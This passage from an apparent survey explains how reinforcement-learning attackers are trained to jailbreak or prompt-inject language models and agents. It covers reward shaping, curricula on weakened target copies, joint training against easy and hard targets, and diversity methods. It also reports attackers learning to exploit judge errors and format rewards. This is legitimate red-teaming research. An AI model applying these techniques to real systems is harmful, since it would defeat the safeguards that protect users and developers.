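Here π_θ is the current attacker, treated as a probability distribution over prompts, and π_0 is the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ / π_0) over the attacker's own prompts, and β sets its weight. A prompt that the attacker has become 1,000 times more likely to write contributes about 7β. The usual reason for the penalty is to keep the prompts close to natural language (*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, 2024).

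With black-box access, the program cannot compute how a small change in the prompt would change the reward. Policy gradient methods get around this with an identity. The gradient of the expected reward equals

E[R(x, q, z) ∇ log π_θ(q | x)]

The term ∇ log π_θ(q | x) is the direction in which to move the attacker's parameters to make q more probable. It depends only on the attacker's network, so the program can always compute it. The program samples some prompts, multiplies each prompt's direction by its reward, and moves the parameters along the average of these products.

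This estimate is noisy, and with rewards of 0 and 1 it ignores failed prompts altogether. Subtracting a baseline, meaning the reward to expect on that request, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. Prompts that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so. Advantage actor-critic and the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several prompts for the same request and compares them with each other. Attempt i gets the advantage

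A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and the program uses A_i in place of the raw reward. For a group of four attempts, the advantages work out as follows.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the update makes the successful prompt more probable and the three failures less probable. A prompt that is the only success in its group gets a larger increase than one of two successes, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of any token, so that a single lucky group doesn't change the attacker drastically.

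In the last row, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes all four advantages zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group.

### When every attempt fails

The last row is the normal case at the start of training against a robust target. A group of eight attempts contains at least one success 34% of the time when the per-sample success chance α is 0.05, but only 0.8% of the time when α is 0.001.

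Longer training helps only up to a point. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer on 310 goals, with eight attempts per goal in each of 40 passes through the data, for a total of 99,200 attempts. If α were one in 100,000, the whole run would be expected to produce about one success.

Older experiments had already shown that an attacker's progress depends heavily on its initial success rate. *No Offense Taken* (2023) used PPO to train small attackers, based on GPT-2 Large, to provoke offensive replies. An attacker that started with a 42% success rate reached 69%, while one that started at 3.7% reached only 4.2%. The reward was a function of a classifier's estimated probability of offensiveness, so it was never exactly zero, but it still gave the weaker attacker little to learn from.

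*AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on jailbreaks. Its plain PPO attacker scored 0.5% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, about the same as sending the harmful requests unaltered (0.45%). An untrained attacker shown four example strategies scored 6.8%. The paper points out that training can still change the attacker when the target refuses everything. The objective usually contains other terms, such as a reward for varied prompts, and only these still respond to changes in the attacker, so it gets better at something other than jailbreaking.

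Wen and colleagues saw the same divide between targets. Attackers trained with plain GRPO had a success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model without special protection, but near zero against commercial models and models trained to resist prompt injections.

### Rewards for partial progress

The remedies all change the reward so that some failed prompts score higher than others. Liu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a copy of the target on harmful answers to weaken it. Their system, Auto-RT, sends each prompt to both models and scores it 0 if neither gives a harmful answer, 1 if only the weakened copy does, and 2 if both do.

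Replacing plain PPO with Auto-RT raised the ASR on held-out requests from 17.8% to 55.4% against Vicuna-13B, from 0.5% to 13.5% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 2.1% to 11.0% against Llama-2-13B-Chat. Each figure is an average over the 100 best strategies the method found. Auto-RT also ends and penalizes an attempt if its strategy repeats earlier ones or its prompt strays from the request, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

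The method assumes that a prompt that works on the real target will also work on the weakened copy. Too much fine-tuning breaks this assumption, because the copy becomes a different model with different weaknesses. Liu and colleagues therefore weaken the target in stages and look for reversals, where a prompt succeeds on one version but fails on a weaker one. They use the last version before reversals become common. Making these copies requires the target's weights or permission to fine-tune it, so an attacker facing a closed model would often need a substitute model.

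Guo and colleagues trained their attacker against three weakened copies of the target, from weakest to strongest. They made the copies by fine-tuning the target on 100 harmful answers for three, two or one passes. When they trained the attacker against the original target instead, the reward did not rise steadily.

Before this curriculum, Jailbreak-R1 went through two stages of training. It first imitated 2,000 example attacks, each with written reasoning about strategy. It then practised on 1,000 requests and was rewarded for writing varied prompts that kept to the request, without being tested against a target model. Across eight models, Jailbreak-R1 had an average ASR of about 65% on the HarmBench benchmark, against 56% for a version trained without the examples. Even the strongest copy in the curriculum had undergone one pass of harmful fine-tuning, so these results show that attacks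 learned on damaged models can work on intact ones.

Wen and colleagues found that easy-to-hard training could also fail. They trained an attacker on an open Llama model and then continued on GPT-4o, where it still earned almost no reward. But partway through training on an easy target, some of its attacks had worked on a robust one, before the attacker became too specialized. So they trained against both kinds of target at once. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the reward was:

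- 1 if the attack succeeded on both targets
- w if it succeeded only on the robust target
- 1 − w if it succeeded only on the easy target
- 0 if it failed on both

The untrained attacker succeeded on 0% of test goals against GPT-4o, as did an attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training against both models together raised the success rate to 98%. The attacker reached 72% against GPT-5 when GPT-5-mini was added as an intermediate target. An all-or-nothing reward made training much slower and the final attacker much weaker.

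Moving from easy to hard targets worked for Jailbreak-R1 but failed here, and the reason is unclear. Jailbreak-R1's easier targets were weakened copies of the same model, which likely helped because each stage left the attacker with prompts that had some chance of working at the next. A Llama model and GPT-4o have much less in common. Jailbreak-R1 also kept a diversity reward and a drift penalty, which may have slowed the attacker's specialization. Neither group tested these explanations.

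The two groups treat the drift penalty differently. Wen and colleagues removed it because even β = 0.01 made the attacker noticeably worse. This makes sense when the starting model almost never succeeds, because the attacker then has to learn to write prompts it would rarely have produced at first, and the penalty discourages that change. Their attacks stayed readable anyway, probably because the attacker began as a fluent language model.

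*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject, which needs no second target. It uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each new injection is more likely to succeed than the best one so far, and adds the resulting probability to the reward, so four failed attempts receive four different scores. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for the best hand-written template.

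The extra score is only another model's prediction of what will work, so Chen and colleagues reduce its weight as training progresses. AutoInject is only partly amortized because it mostly trains a separate attacker for each pair of user task and injected goal, with up to 260 attempts per pair. This makes it closer to per-prompt optimization than to a model that can attack anything immediately.

### Why this failed in 2024

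Paulus and colleagues first tried to train AdvPrompter with policy gradients, but reported that this did not produce an effective attacker. They settled on alternating search and fine-tuning instead. Two of them, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, later worked on RL-Hammer, whose paper reports attack success rates of 99% against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AdvBench, using the same split of requests as AdvPrompter.

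RL-Hammer differed from AdvPrompter in several ways. AdvPrompter started from a base model and added a short suffix to a fixed request, with a penalty for improbable text. RL-Hammer started from an instruction-following model, could rewrite the whole request, and had no such penalty. It also trained on an easy target alongside the hard one. AdvPrompter's warm start on Vicuna-13B served a similar purpose, but it supplied examples to imitate rather than a reward. Wen and colleagues showed that joint training, partial credit and dropping the drift penalty each helped RL-Hammer. They did not try these changes on AdvPrompter, so it is unclear which would have helped the 2024 attempt most.

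On the same test, Jailbreak-R1's measured success rate against GPT-4o was 10% with one attempt and 47% with ten. Comparing these figures with RL-Hammer's is weak evidence about the two training methods, because RL-Hammer had trained against GPT-4o itself. Jailbreak-R1's curriculum required weakened copies of its target, which its developers could not have made from GPT-4o without fine-tuning access.

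### Which design choices matter

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of a reinforcement-learning attack one at a time. Its agent is much simpler than the attackers above because it does not write text. At each step, the agent chooses one of five edits, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a helper model applies the edit to a jailbreak template. An episode is a series of these edits.

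The study compared two rewards, both based on a reference answer to each harmful question. The dense reward was the average similarity between the target's answers and the references, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sparse reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table gives the resulting ASRs.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14% | 37% | 32% |
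| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16% | 46% | 63% |
| Tiny-aya-global | 39% | 49% | 59% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the dense reward helps against targets that refuse more often. The dense reward did better in every test where a separate safety model screened the prompts and answers, which supports this explanation. But the sparse reward worked better on Qwen3-4B, which resisted unmodified requests at least as well as Llama-3.2-3B. The differences on the Llama models are also small, with overlapping confidence intervals.

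Another explanation is that the sparse reward nearly matches the study's definition of success, a similarity of at least 0.7 and no refusal words. It makes sense to train on that measure when successes are common enough to learn from. The dense reward can keep rising as answers become slightly more similar to the references while staying below 0.7.

Attacks on Llama improved with longer episodes, attacks on Qwen did best with only five edits, and episode length made little difference on Tiny-aya. The number of training questions had a more consistent effect. Training on five questions gave the worst results on all four targets, and training on 20 gave the best, ahead of the full set of 520. A larger set may need more training than the study allowed.

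By comparison, the learning algorithm hardly mattered. PPO performed about as well as double deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of directly adjusting the probability of choosing it. Doubling the number of available edits to ten made the agent worse, although it could still choose any of the original five. This again suggests that exploration is hard, and an attacker that writes its own text has far more than ten options to explore.

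The study's abstract attributes success mainly to dense rewards and long episodes, but its results don't fully support this. Without the added safety models, both helped only on the Llama targets. The evidence better supports the broader conclusion that the set-up of the problem matters more than the choice between these two algorithms. That evidence comes from small open models and an agent that picks edits, so the conclusion may not hold for attackers that write prompts.

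### When the attacker learns the judge's mistakes

A judge's errors distort measurements during evaluation, but during training they also change the attacker, because it is rewarded for every false positive and becomes more likely to write similar prompts.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the judge recognizes every success but also passes 5.8% of failures, the false positive rate of the best judge in Mu's comparison. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would reward one success and about 58 failures, so 98% of the rewards would be mistakes. A robust target therefore makes the training signal less accurate as well as sparser. If the false positives have something in common, such as a harmless change of subject, the attacker will learn to produce it.

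To keep the attacker from changing the subject, Guo and colleagues used a small classifier to check whether each prompt was still a request for the original harm. During the warm-up stage, prompts that failed this check received no reward. But such a classifier also makes errors, and the attacker can learn to exploit them in the same way.

Wen and colleagues saw an attacker exploit a much simpler reward, one for correct formatting. The attacker sometimes wrote extremely long or endless prompts, so they required it to enclose each prompt in special markers. When they rewarded it separately for using the markers, it quickly learned the format and neglected the attack, even when this reward had a small weight.

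The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why the small weight did not prevent this. Suppose all four attacks in a group fail, but one earns 0.01 for its format. The mean reward is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so the advantage is +1.73 for that attack and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if that attack had succeeded. A small reward has as much effect as a large one when it is the only reward that differs within a group. The solution was to give a reward of 1 only when a prompt both succeeded and had the right format.

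AutoInject's comparison scores are magnified in the same way. Before the first success, small differences in GPT-4o-mini's estimates determine the whole update, even if they are noise.

When the same judge is used for training and evaluation, an attacker can learn to fool the judge and have those outputs counted as successes. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own system, *TRAP*, which learns to choose among 164 known jailbreak strategies. The same evaluator supplies the reward and determines the reported ASR, which was between 46% and 98% on the six models where TRAP beat the other methods. They therefore compared all the methods under nine automated judging procedures and checked the judges against human labels.

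The gap between GASP's scores under its own judge and under StrongREJECT may be an example of this. RL-Hammer's near-perfect AdvBench results also deserve some caution. Wen and colleagues name only the HarmBench classifier as the judge for that experiment. If it also supplied the training reward, some of the measured successes could be answers that merely satisfy the classifier.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoided language-model judges because such judges can become unreliable on adversarial text. They instead scored a target's responses by their similarity to reference answers from an older model without safety training. Some of those reference answers may be refusals, so a target could score well by refusing in similar words.

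### Attacks on agents, where success is an action

Judging an attack is easier when the attacker wants an AI agent to do something, such as send an email or transfer money. A program can check whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments. RL-Hammer and AutoInject used such checks for prompt injection.

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attack another model through conversation. The attacker, Slingshot, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no tools. Its target, the Operator, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with access to tools and private data in simulated settings such as a bank or an office. An attack succeeds if the environment's records show that the Operator carried out the prohibited action.

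An agent can also fail at a harmful task through incompetence. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the attacker's goals as ordinary user instructions, in the AgentDojo simulation that Slingshot also uses, it completed only 63% of them. An attacker trained on tasks like these might just learn to give clearer instructions. Nellessen and Kachman therefore made 575 variants of some hand-written tasks, ran an untrained attacker 100 times on each, and kept those where most failures were refusals:

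- **Training:** 70 tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded 6% to 20% of the time, with refusals in more than half of the failures.
- **Testing:** 41 tasks on which it succeeded at least once but no more than 6% of the time, with refusals in more than 80% of the failures.

This selection also made rewards less sparse. Slingshot made 16 attempts per group, so even at a success rate of 6%, about 63% of groups would contain at least one success. Half of the training attempts faced an Operator with an ordinary system prompt, and the other half faced one told to watch for security threats.

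The reward for each conversation was

R = (S + C) × P_quit × P_refusal × P_gibberish

S is 1 if the prohibited action took place and 0 otherwise. C is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how coherent the attacker's strategy was. The other factors are normally 1, but P_quit falls to 0.4 if the Operator ends the conversation, P_refusal falls to 0.5 if the judge detects a refusal, and P_gibberish falls to 0.2 or less if the text is repetitive or garbled.

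Training took about 156 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The table compares Slingshot with the same model before training, when it had only a prompt telling it how to attack.

| Result on the 41 test tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| ASR@10 | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts that met a refusal | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Average attempts to first success, on solved tasks | 52.3 | 1.3 |

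As with AdvPrompter, the successes were unevenly spread across tasks. An ASR@10 of 80% suggests that the attacker could almost never solve around eight of the 41 tasks, but solved most of the others on the first or second try. The last row of the table leaves out tasks that the attacker never solved, so its two figures may describe different sets of tasks.

A judge still influenced the training through the coherence score. A failed attack with perfect coherence could receive a reward of 1, the same as a successful attack with zero coherence. Exploiting this would not have helped the attacker in the final test, which counted only actions. An attacker trained without the coherence score reached an ASR of 58.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on it. That attacker used one message per attack, while the main one trained on conversations with up to three messages. A separate test found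 only a small difference between the two formats.

Without the gibberish penalty, Slingshot often filled its 1,024-token limit by repeating the same demand. It learned to send short, command-like messages once the penalty was added, and letting it hold a longer conversation added little. The test tasks may have been more like the training tasks than they appear. Nellessen and Kachman divided the variants by difficulty, so a test task could differ from a training task only in its wording or in a detail such as the number of the document to steal.

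The Slingshot experiment did not need a judge in its final test because the harm was an action that a program could detect. When an attacker asks for dangerous instructions, the only result is text, so a human or automated judge still has to decide whether it would help someone cause harm.

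## Keeping a trained attacker from repeating itself

An attacker trained only to succeed tends to settle on a few attacks that work and repeat them. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a group of similar attacks that all earn a high reward. Because the objective rewards only success, collapse can happen even when nothing is wrong with the training.

Suppose an attacker has only three attacks, A, B and C, which succeed against a target 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If it uses them with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, its expected reward is

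0.9 p_A + 0.8 p_B + 0.7 p_C

Moving probability from B or C to A always raises this sum, so the best policy is to use A every time. Policy gradient training approaches this policy gradually. With equal probabilities the average reward is 0.8, so the typical update favours A, discourages C and leaves B unchanged. Once A becomes more common, the average rises above 0.8 and the updates discourage B as well.

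An attacker model that collapses to repeating one attack can break the target on fewer requests than one that uses several. Suppose attacks A, B and C work on 90%, 80% and 70% of requests, independently of each other, and each attack either always works on a given request or never does. Repeating A breaks only 90% of requests, however many times it is tried, but trying each attack once breaks 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 of them, or 99.4%. A developer who tests a model with the collapsed attacker would find and block only A, and B and C would still work.

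The drift penalty from the previous section reduces the collapse. With the penalty, the best policy gives each prompt q a probability proportional to π_0(q) exp(R(q)/β), where π_0 is the starting model, R(q) is the prompt's expected reward, and β is the penalty's weight. If the starting model uses the three attacks equally, B and C keep some probability at β = 0.1, but A gets more than 99.99% of it at β = 0.01.

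| Policy | A | B | C | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Maximize reward with a drift penalty, β = 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 86% |
| Sample in proportion to reward | 38% | 33% | 29% | 81% |

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty needs careful tuning because it only opposes a pressure that the objective keeps applying. The paper instead proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. If A has reached 90% and C has fallen to 5%, A's adjusted reward is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and C's is 0.7/0.05 = 14, so training moves back toward C. Training stops shifting the probabilities when all three ratios are equal, which happens at the values in the last row of the table.

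### How far real attackers narrow

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the loss of diversity in a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained with GRPO and rewarded only for success. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests. Tava converted each attack into an embedding, a vector that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings, and averaged the distances between attacks on the same request.

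After 24 updates, the average distance had fallen to 61% to 63% of its starting value in all three runs, while first-attempt success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed. Tava chose when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow, but the three runs agree closely.

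Collapse can be much more severe. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an attacker trained with a basic policy gradient method against Gemma-2B, a small open model, ended up writing almost the same prompt every time. That prompt succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma-2B and 91% on a Mistral model, but never on nine other models.

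Tava's attacker was given a harmful request and had to get it answered, so it could collapse only in how it attacked. The attacker in Lee and colleagues' experiment could write any prompt that might draw a harmful answer, so it could also collapse onto a single subject. Most of the remedies below come from experiments where the attacker could choose its subject, and they may help less when the request is fixed.

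### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to pay the attacker for writing something new. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* adds two kinds of term to the penalized reward:

E[R − β KL − λ_E log π_θ(q) + Σ λ_i B_i(q)]

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts. This bonus does not depend on what the attacker wrote earlier in training, so the attacker can earn it by choosing at random among the same prompts each time. Each B_i is a novelty reward, which falls as a prompt becomes more similar to the attacker's earlier ones. One novelty reward counts shared runs of words and the other compares embeddings.

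The paper also tested simpler changes. A heavier drift penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, added less variety than the novelty rewards did. The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat that a classifier labeled toxic. Some of these successes look doubtful. For example, the classifier assigned a 94% probability of toxicity to an answer that only explained that a language model could not realistically become a doctor.

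Later groups had less success with the method. Lee and colleagues' version found no working prompts against Gemma-2B or Llama-2-7B-Chat. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. These groups were testing the method as a rival to their own, and the original paper warns that the novelty weights may need tuning for each model or task, so poor settings may explain some of the failures.

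### Sampling in proportion to reward

A second remedy replaces the goal of maximizing reward with a target distribution, in which better attacks are more likely but weaker ones keep some probability. Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method for training a model to sample objects in proportion to a score. They gave each prompt q the weight

w(q) = exp((1/β) E[log c(q, z)]) × π_0(q)^(1/γ)

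where c(q, z) is a classifier's probability that the answer z is harmful. The first factor favours effective prompts and the second favours natural language. The target distribution is p*(q) = w(q)/Z, where Z is the sum of the weights of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, so the program learns an estimate of it while training the attacker to minimize

(log Z + log π_θ(q) − log w(q))²

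This loss is zero for every prompt when the attacker matches the target distribution.

The distribution closely resembles the best policy under a drift penalty, so the advantage must come largely from how training proceeds. An ordinary policy gradient learns from prompts that the current attacker writes, so training seldom revisits an attack that has become rare. The GFlowNet loss works on any prompt, so the program can store successful attacks and keep training on them.

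The choice of constants still affects how varied the attacks are. If the classifier gave A, B and C scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and all three were equally natural, an attacker trained with β = 1 would use them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. With β = 0.1 the shares would be 72%, 22% and 6%, and with β = 0.01 the attacker would use A almost exclusively. Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. Some settings gave effective attacks with little variety, while others gave varied attacks that were less effective.

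They therefore added a second stage. The program keeps every prompt from the first stage that passes thresholds for harm and naturalness, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all equally. Against Gemma-2B, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%, and the resulting prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on ten other models. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took two.

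GFlowNets can still collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame errors in the estimate of Z, along with noisy scores from the classifier. They train on pairs of prompts instead:

[log(π_θ(q₁)/π_θ(q₂)) − log(w(q₁)/w(q₂))]²

Z cancels out because the loss depends only on how much more likely one prompt is than the other. For example, if A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, the attacker should write them in a ratio of 9 to 8. The program also skips pairs whose scores are so close that the difference may be noise.

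Much of Kwon and colleagues' improvement came from a simpler change to how they kept prompts fluent. Without any control on fluency, the attackers exploited the classifier's unreliable scores for gibberish and found no real attacks. Weighting prompts by their probability under the starting model fixed that but kept the attacker close to what this model would have written anyway. Replacing the weighting with a filter that rejects only prompts containing very improbable words raised the ordinary GFlowNet's total from 14 distinct successful attacks to 67. The pairwise loss raised this to 108, and ignoring the close pairs raised it to 121.

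Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, reach a similar target through Bayes' rule. They ask which prompts are likely, given that the target has produced a harmful answer y*:

P(q | y*) ∝ P(y* | q) π_0(q)

They cannot compute P(y* | q) with black-box access, so a judge's score J(q, z) takes its place. The attacker then maximizes

E[log J(q, z) + log π_0(q) − log π_θ(q)]

The last term penalizes the attacker for putting too much probability on any one prompt. The method is called variational inference, but its objective is the same as that of reinforcement learning with log J as the reward and a drift penalty of weight 1.

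VERA trains a separate attacker for each harmful request. That attacker can write many attacks on its request, but a new request requires new training. VERA's attacks on Vicuna-7B shared fewer phrases with one another than those of two methods that start from hand-written templates. But the published procedure stops at the first success, because longer training made the attacker degenerate. The variety may therefore come partly from the starting model, which has had little time to collapse into repetition.

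### Choosing a goal before attacking it

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates generating goals from training the attacker. A language model first produces thousands of varied goals, either by inventing them or by rewriting old human attacks. For each goal, it also writes a yes-or-no question about the target's answer to test whether the attack succeeded. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. Ordinary prompting can easily produce the goals because they need to be varied but don't have to work as attacks.

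This left a second kind of repetition, because the attacker pursued different goals with the same few tactics. So Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had it make five attempts in a row at each goal during training. It could see its earlier attempts, and each new one earned a diversity reward of

1 − max sim(φ_style(new attempt), φ_style(earlier attempt))

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and the maximum selects the most similar earlier attempt. The program computes φ_style by removing from each embedding the directions that distinguish one goal from another, so what remains should mostly reflect the style of the attack.

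The full reward multiplied this diversity term by the attack's success, its similarity to an example for that goal, and a penalty for length. The length penalty was needed because the attacker had learned to pad its prompts with arbitrary text, which made them look more diverse.

The table shows results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity scores are average embedding distances, and the style score uses φ_style.

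| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

These successes are answers that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged. The one-attempt attacker succeeded only 15% of the time by the test for its assigned goal, and the multi-attempt attackers only 3%. The attackers had learned to elicit answers that the moderation classifier flagged, which supplied half of the success reward, but their attacks mostly had little to do with the assigned goals. The division worked better for prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The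 success rate for prompt injection was 32% with one attempt, 42% with several, and 35% with the style reward.

### Making old attacks stop working

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, change the target during training so that old attacks no longer earn a reward. Their procedure is:

1. Train a GFlowNet attacker for 1,000 steps and save every prompt that the classifier scores as harmful enough.
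2. Fine-tune the target to refuse the prompts saved so far.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights, empty its store of past attacks, and return to step 1.
4. After 5,000 steps in total, train a fresh attacker to imitate the saved prompts from every round.

In the example with three attacks, even an attacker that only maximizes reward would find A in the first round, B in the second and C in the third. The collection keeps growing even though the attacker may collapse onto a single attack in each round. The reset prevents the attacker's specialization in A from carrying over into the next round.

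Yun and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary GFlowNet by training two copies of the target, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method, and then attacking each copy with the other method's prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts got past the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts got past the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The abstract of *Active Attacks* presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio depends on a denominator close to zero, and the 31.28% had a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs. Across four targets, the averages were 28.1% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 120, which still clearly favours Active Attacks. Neither attacker trained against the finished copies, so the test measures the range of attacks each set of prompts covers, not how robust the copies are.

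The repeated fine-tuning added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training. The method requires permission to fine-tune the target, so it suits developers and people working with open models better than an attacker facing a closed one.

Active Attacks found prompts in six of the classifier's 11 categories of harm. The published examples from the ordinary GFlowNet are all requests for someone's address or location. Some of the breadth may come from the classifier's mistakes. For example, it counted a prompt asking for the standard treatment for tetanus as harmful specialized advice.

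### What counts as a different attack

Each measure of diversity captures some differences between attacks and misses others.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance or word overlap | Counts the changes that turn one prompt into another, or the phrases they share | A paraphrase looks like a new attack |
| Embedding distance | Compares the meanings of whole prompts | A new subject can hide an old trick |
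| Distinct successes | Groups similar successful prompts and counts the groups | The count depends on how similar prompts must be to share a group |
| Range of harms | Sorts prompts into categories such as privacy or hate | Different tricks within one category look the same |
| Range of tactics | Sorts attacks by the trick they use | A fixed list of tactics may not include a new one |

Embedding distance is the most common measure of diversity, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that a high score does not guarantee a variety of attack styles or risks. An embedding reflects everything in a prompt, including its subject, tone and details. The trick that gets past safety training may be a small part of the text, so an attacker can score well by changing nearly everything else. Beutel and colleagues give an example of two attacks that ask for different harmful content in the same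 satirical format. They also judged that attacks from a model trained with curiosity rewards looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite scoring better on diversity than those from plain reinforcement learning.

Yun and colleagues responded with a measure called categorical distance, in effect the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories of harm. This measure is also flawed, because prompts classified as harmless count as an extra category, so an attacker that wrote about one subject and failed half the time would score about 0.5.

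*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) measures how varied an attacker's tactics are. GPT-4o assigns each attack to one of 35 known tactics, and the researchers compute the entropy H, in bits, of the share of attacks using each tactic. The effective number of tactics is 2^H, which is 1 if every attack uses the same tactic and 35 if the attacker uses all of them equally. Their trained attacker scored 4.6 and the comparison attacker scored 1.9, so even the more varied one relied mostly on a few tactics.

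*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes an attacker trained with GRPO that came to rely on a few ways of framing its requests. One remedy kept its word choices varied but left its dominant strategy unchanged. The paper concludes that a diversity reward probably has to apply to strategies instead of words. *CoFiBreak* (2026) does this by rewarding an attempt for using a strategy that the others in its GRPO group neglect. It also gives a second reward for finer differences.

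### What variety costs

Training an attacker to vary its attacks normally lowers its success rate somewhat, because the best single attack always succeeds at least as often as a mixture that includes weaker ones. The success rate of Beutel and colleagues' attacker fell by 10 percentage points when they moved from plain reinforcement learning to several attempts per goal, and by another 7 when they added the style reward. On Gemma-2B, Lee and colleagues' two-stage attacker scored 13 points lower than the one that repeated a single prompt. Active Attacks succeeded 89% of the time on the original targets, compared with 97% for the ordinary GFlowNet.

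Kwon and colleagues found almost no loss. They drew 1,024 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B from each attacker and counted groups of similar successes.

| Attacker | Success | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Jailbreak-R1, which was not retrained for this target, succeeded only 7.4% of the time, but nearly all of its roughly 75 successes were distinct. More variety therefore doesn't always make an attacker more useful, and evaluating one requires both its success rate and its variety.

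Variety probably lowered the attacker's success rate so little here because the target was a small model with many weaknesses. When many different attacks work almost every time, an attacker can spread its attempts among them and still succeed about as often. On a target with few weaknesses, most alternatives to the best attack fail, so shifting probability to them lowers the success rate much more. This may be why the first stage of Lee and colleagues' method worked well on models without safety training but much less well on models with it.

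## Attacks sampled from models not trained to attack

A language model not trained to attack hasn't been rewarded for concentrating on a few prompts, so it can easily produce varied attempts. If enough of them succeed, an attacker may not need to train a model to attack at all. Measuring what that training adds therefore means comparing the trained model with one not trained to attack, giving both the same number of attempts.

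### Sampling the prompt from the answer

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it readily gives the probability of an answer y after a prompt q. A jailbreaker has the opposite problem, which is to find prompts that are likely to have come before a particular harmful answer y*. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(q | y*) = p(y* | q) p(q) / p(y*) = p(q, y*) / p(y*)

Suppose there are only two prompts. Prompt A makes up 90% of all prompts and leads to y* 1% of the time, while prompt B makes up 10% and leads to y* 30% of the time. Given y*, the chance that the prompt was B is 0.03 / (0.009 + 0.03), or 77%. Sampling from p(q | y*) therefore favours prompts that tend to produce y*, even if they are rare.

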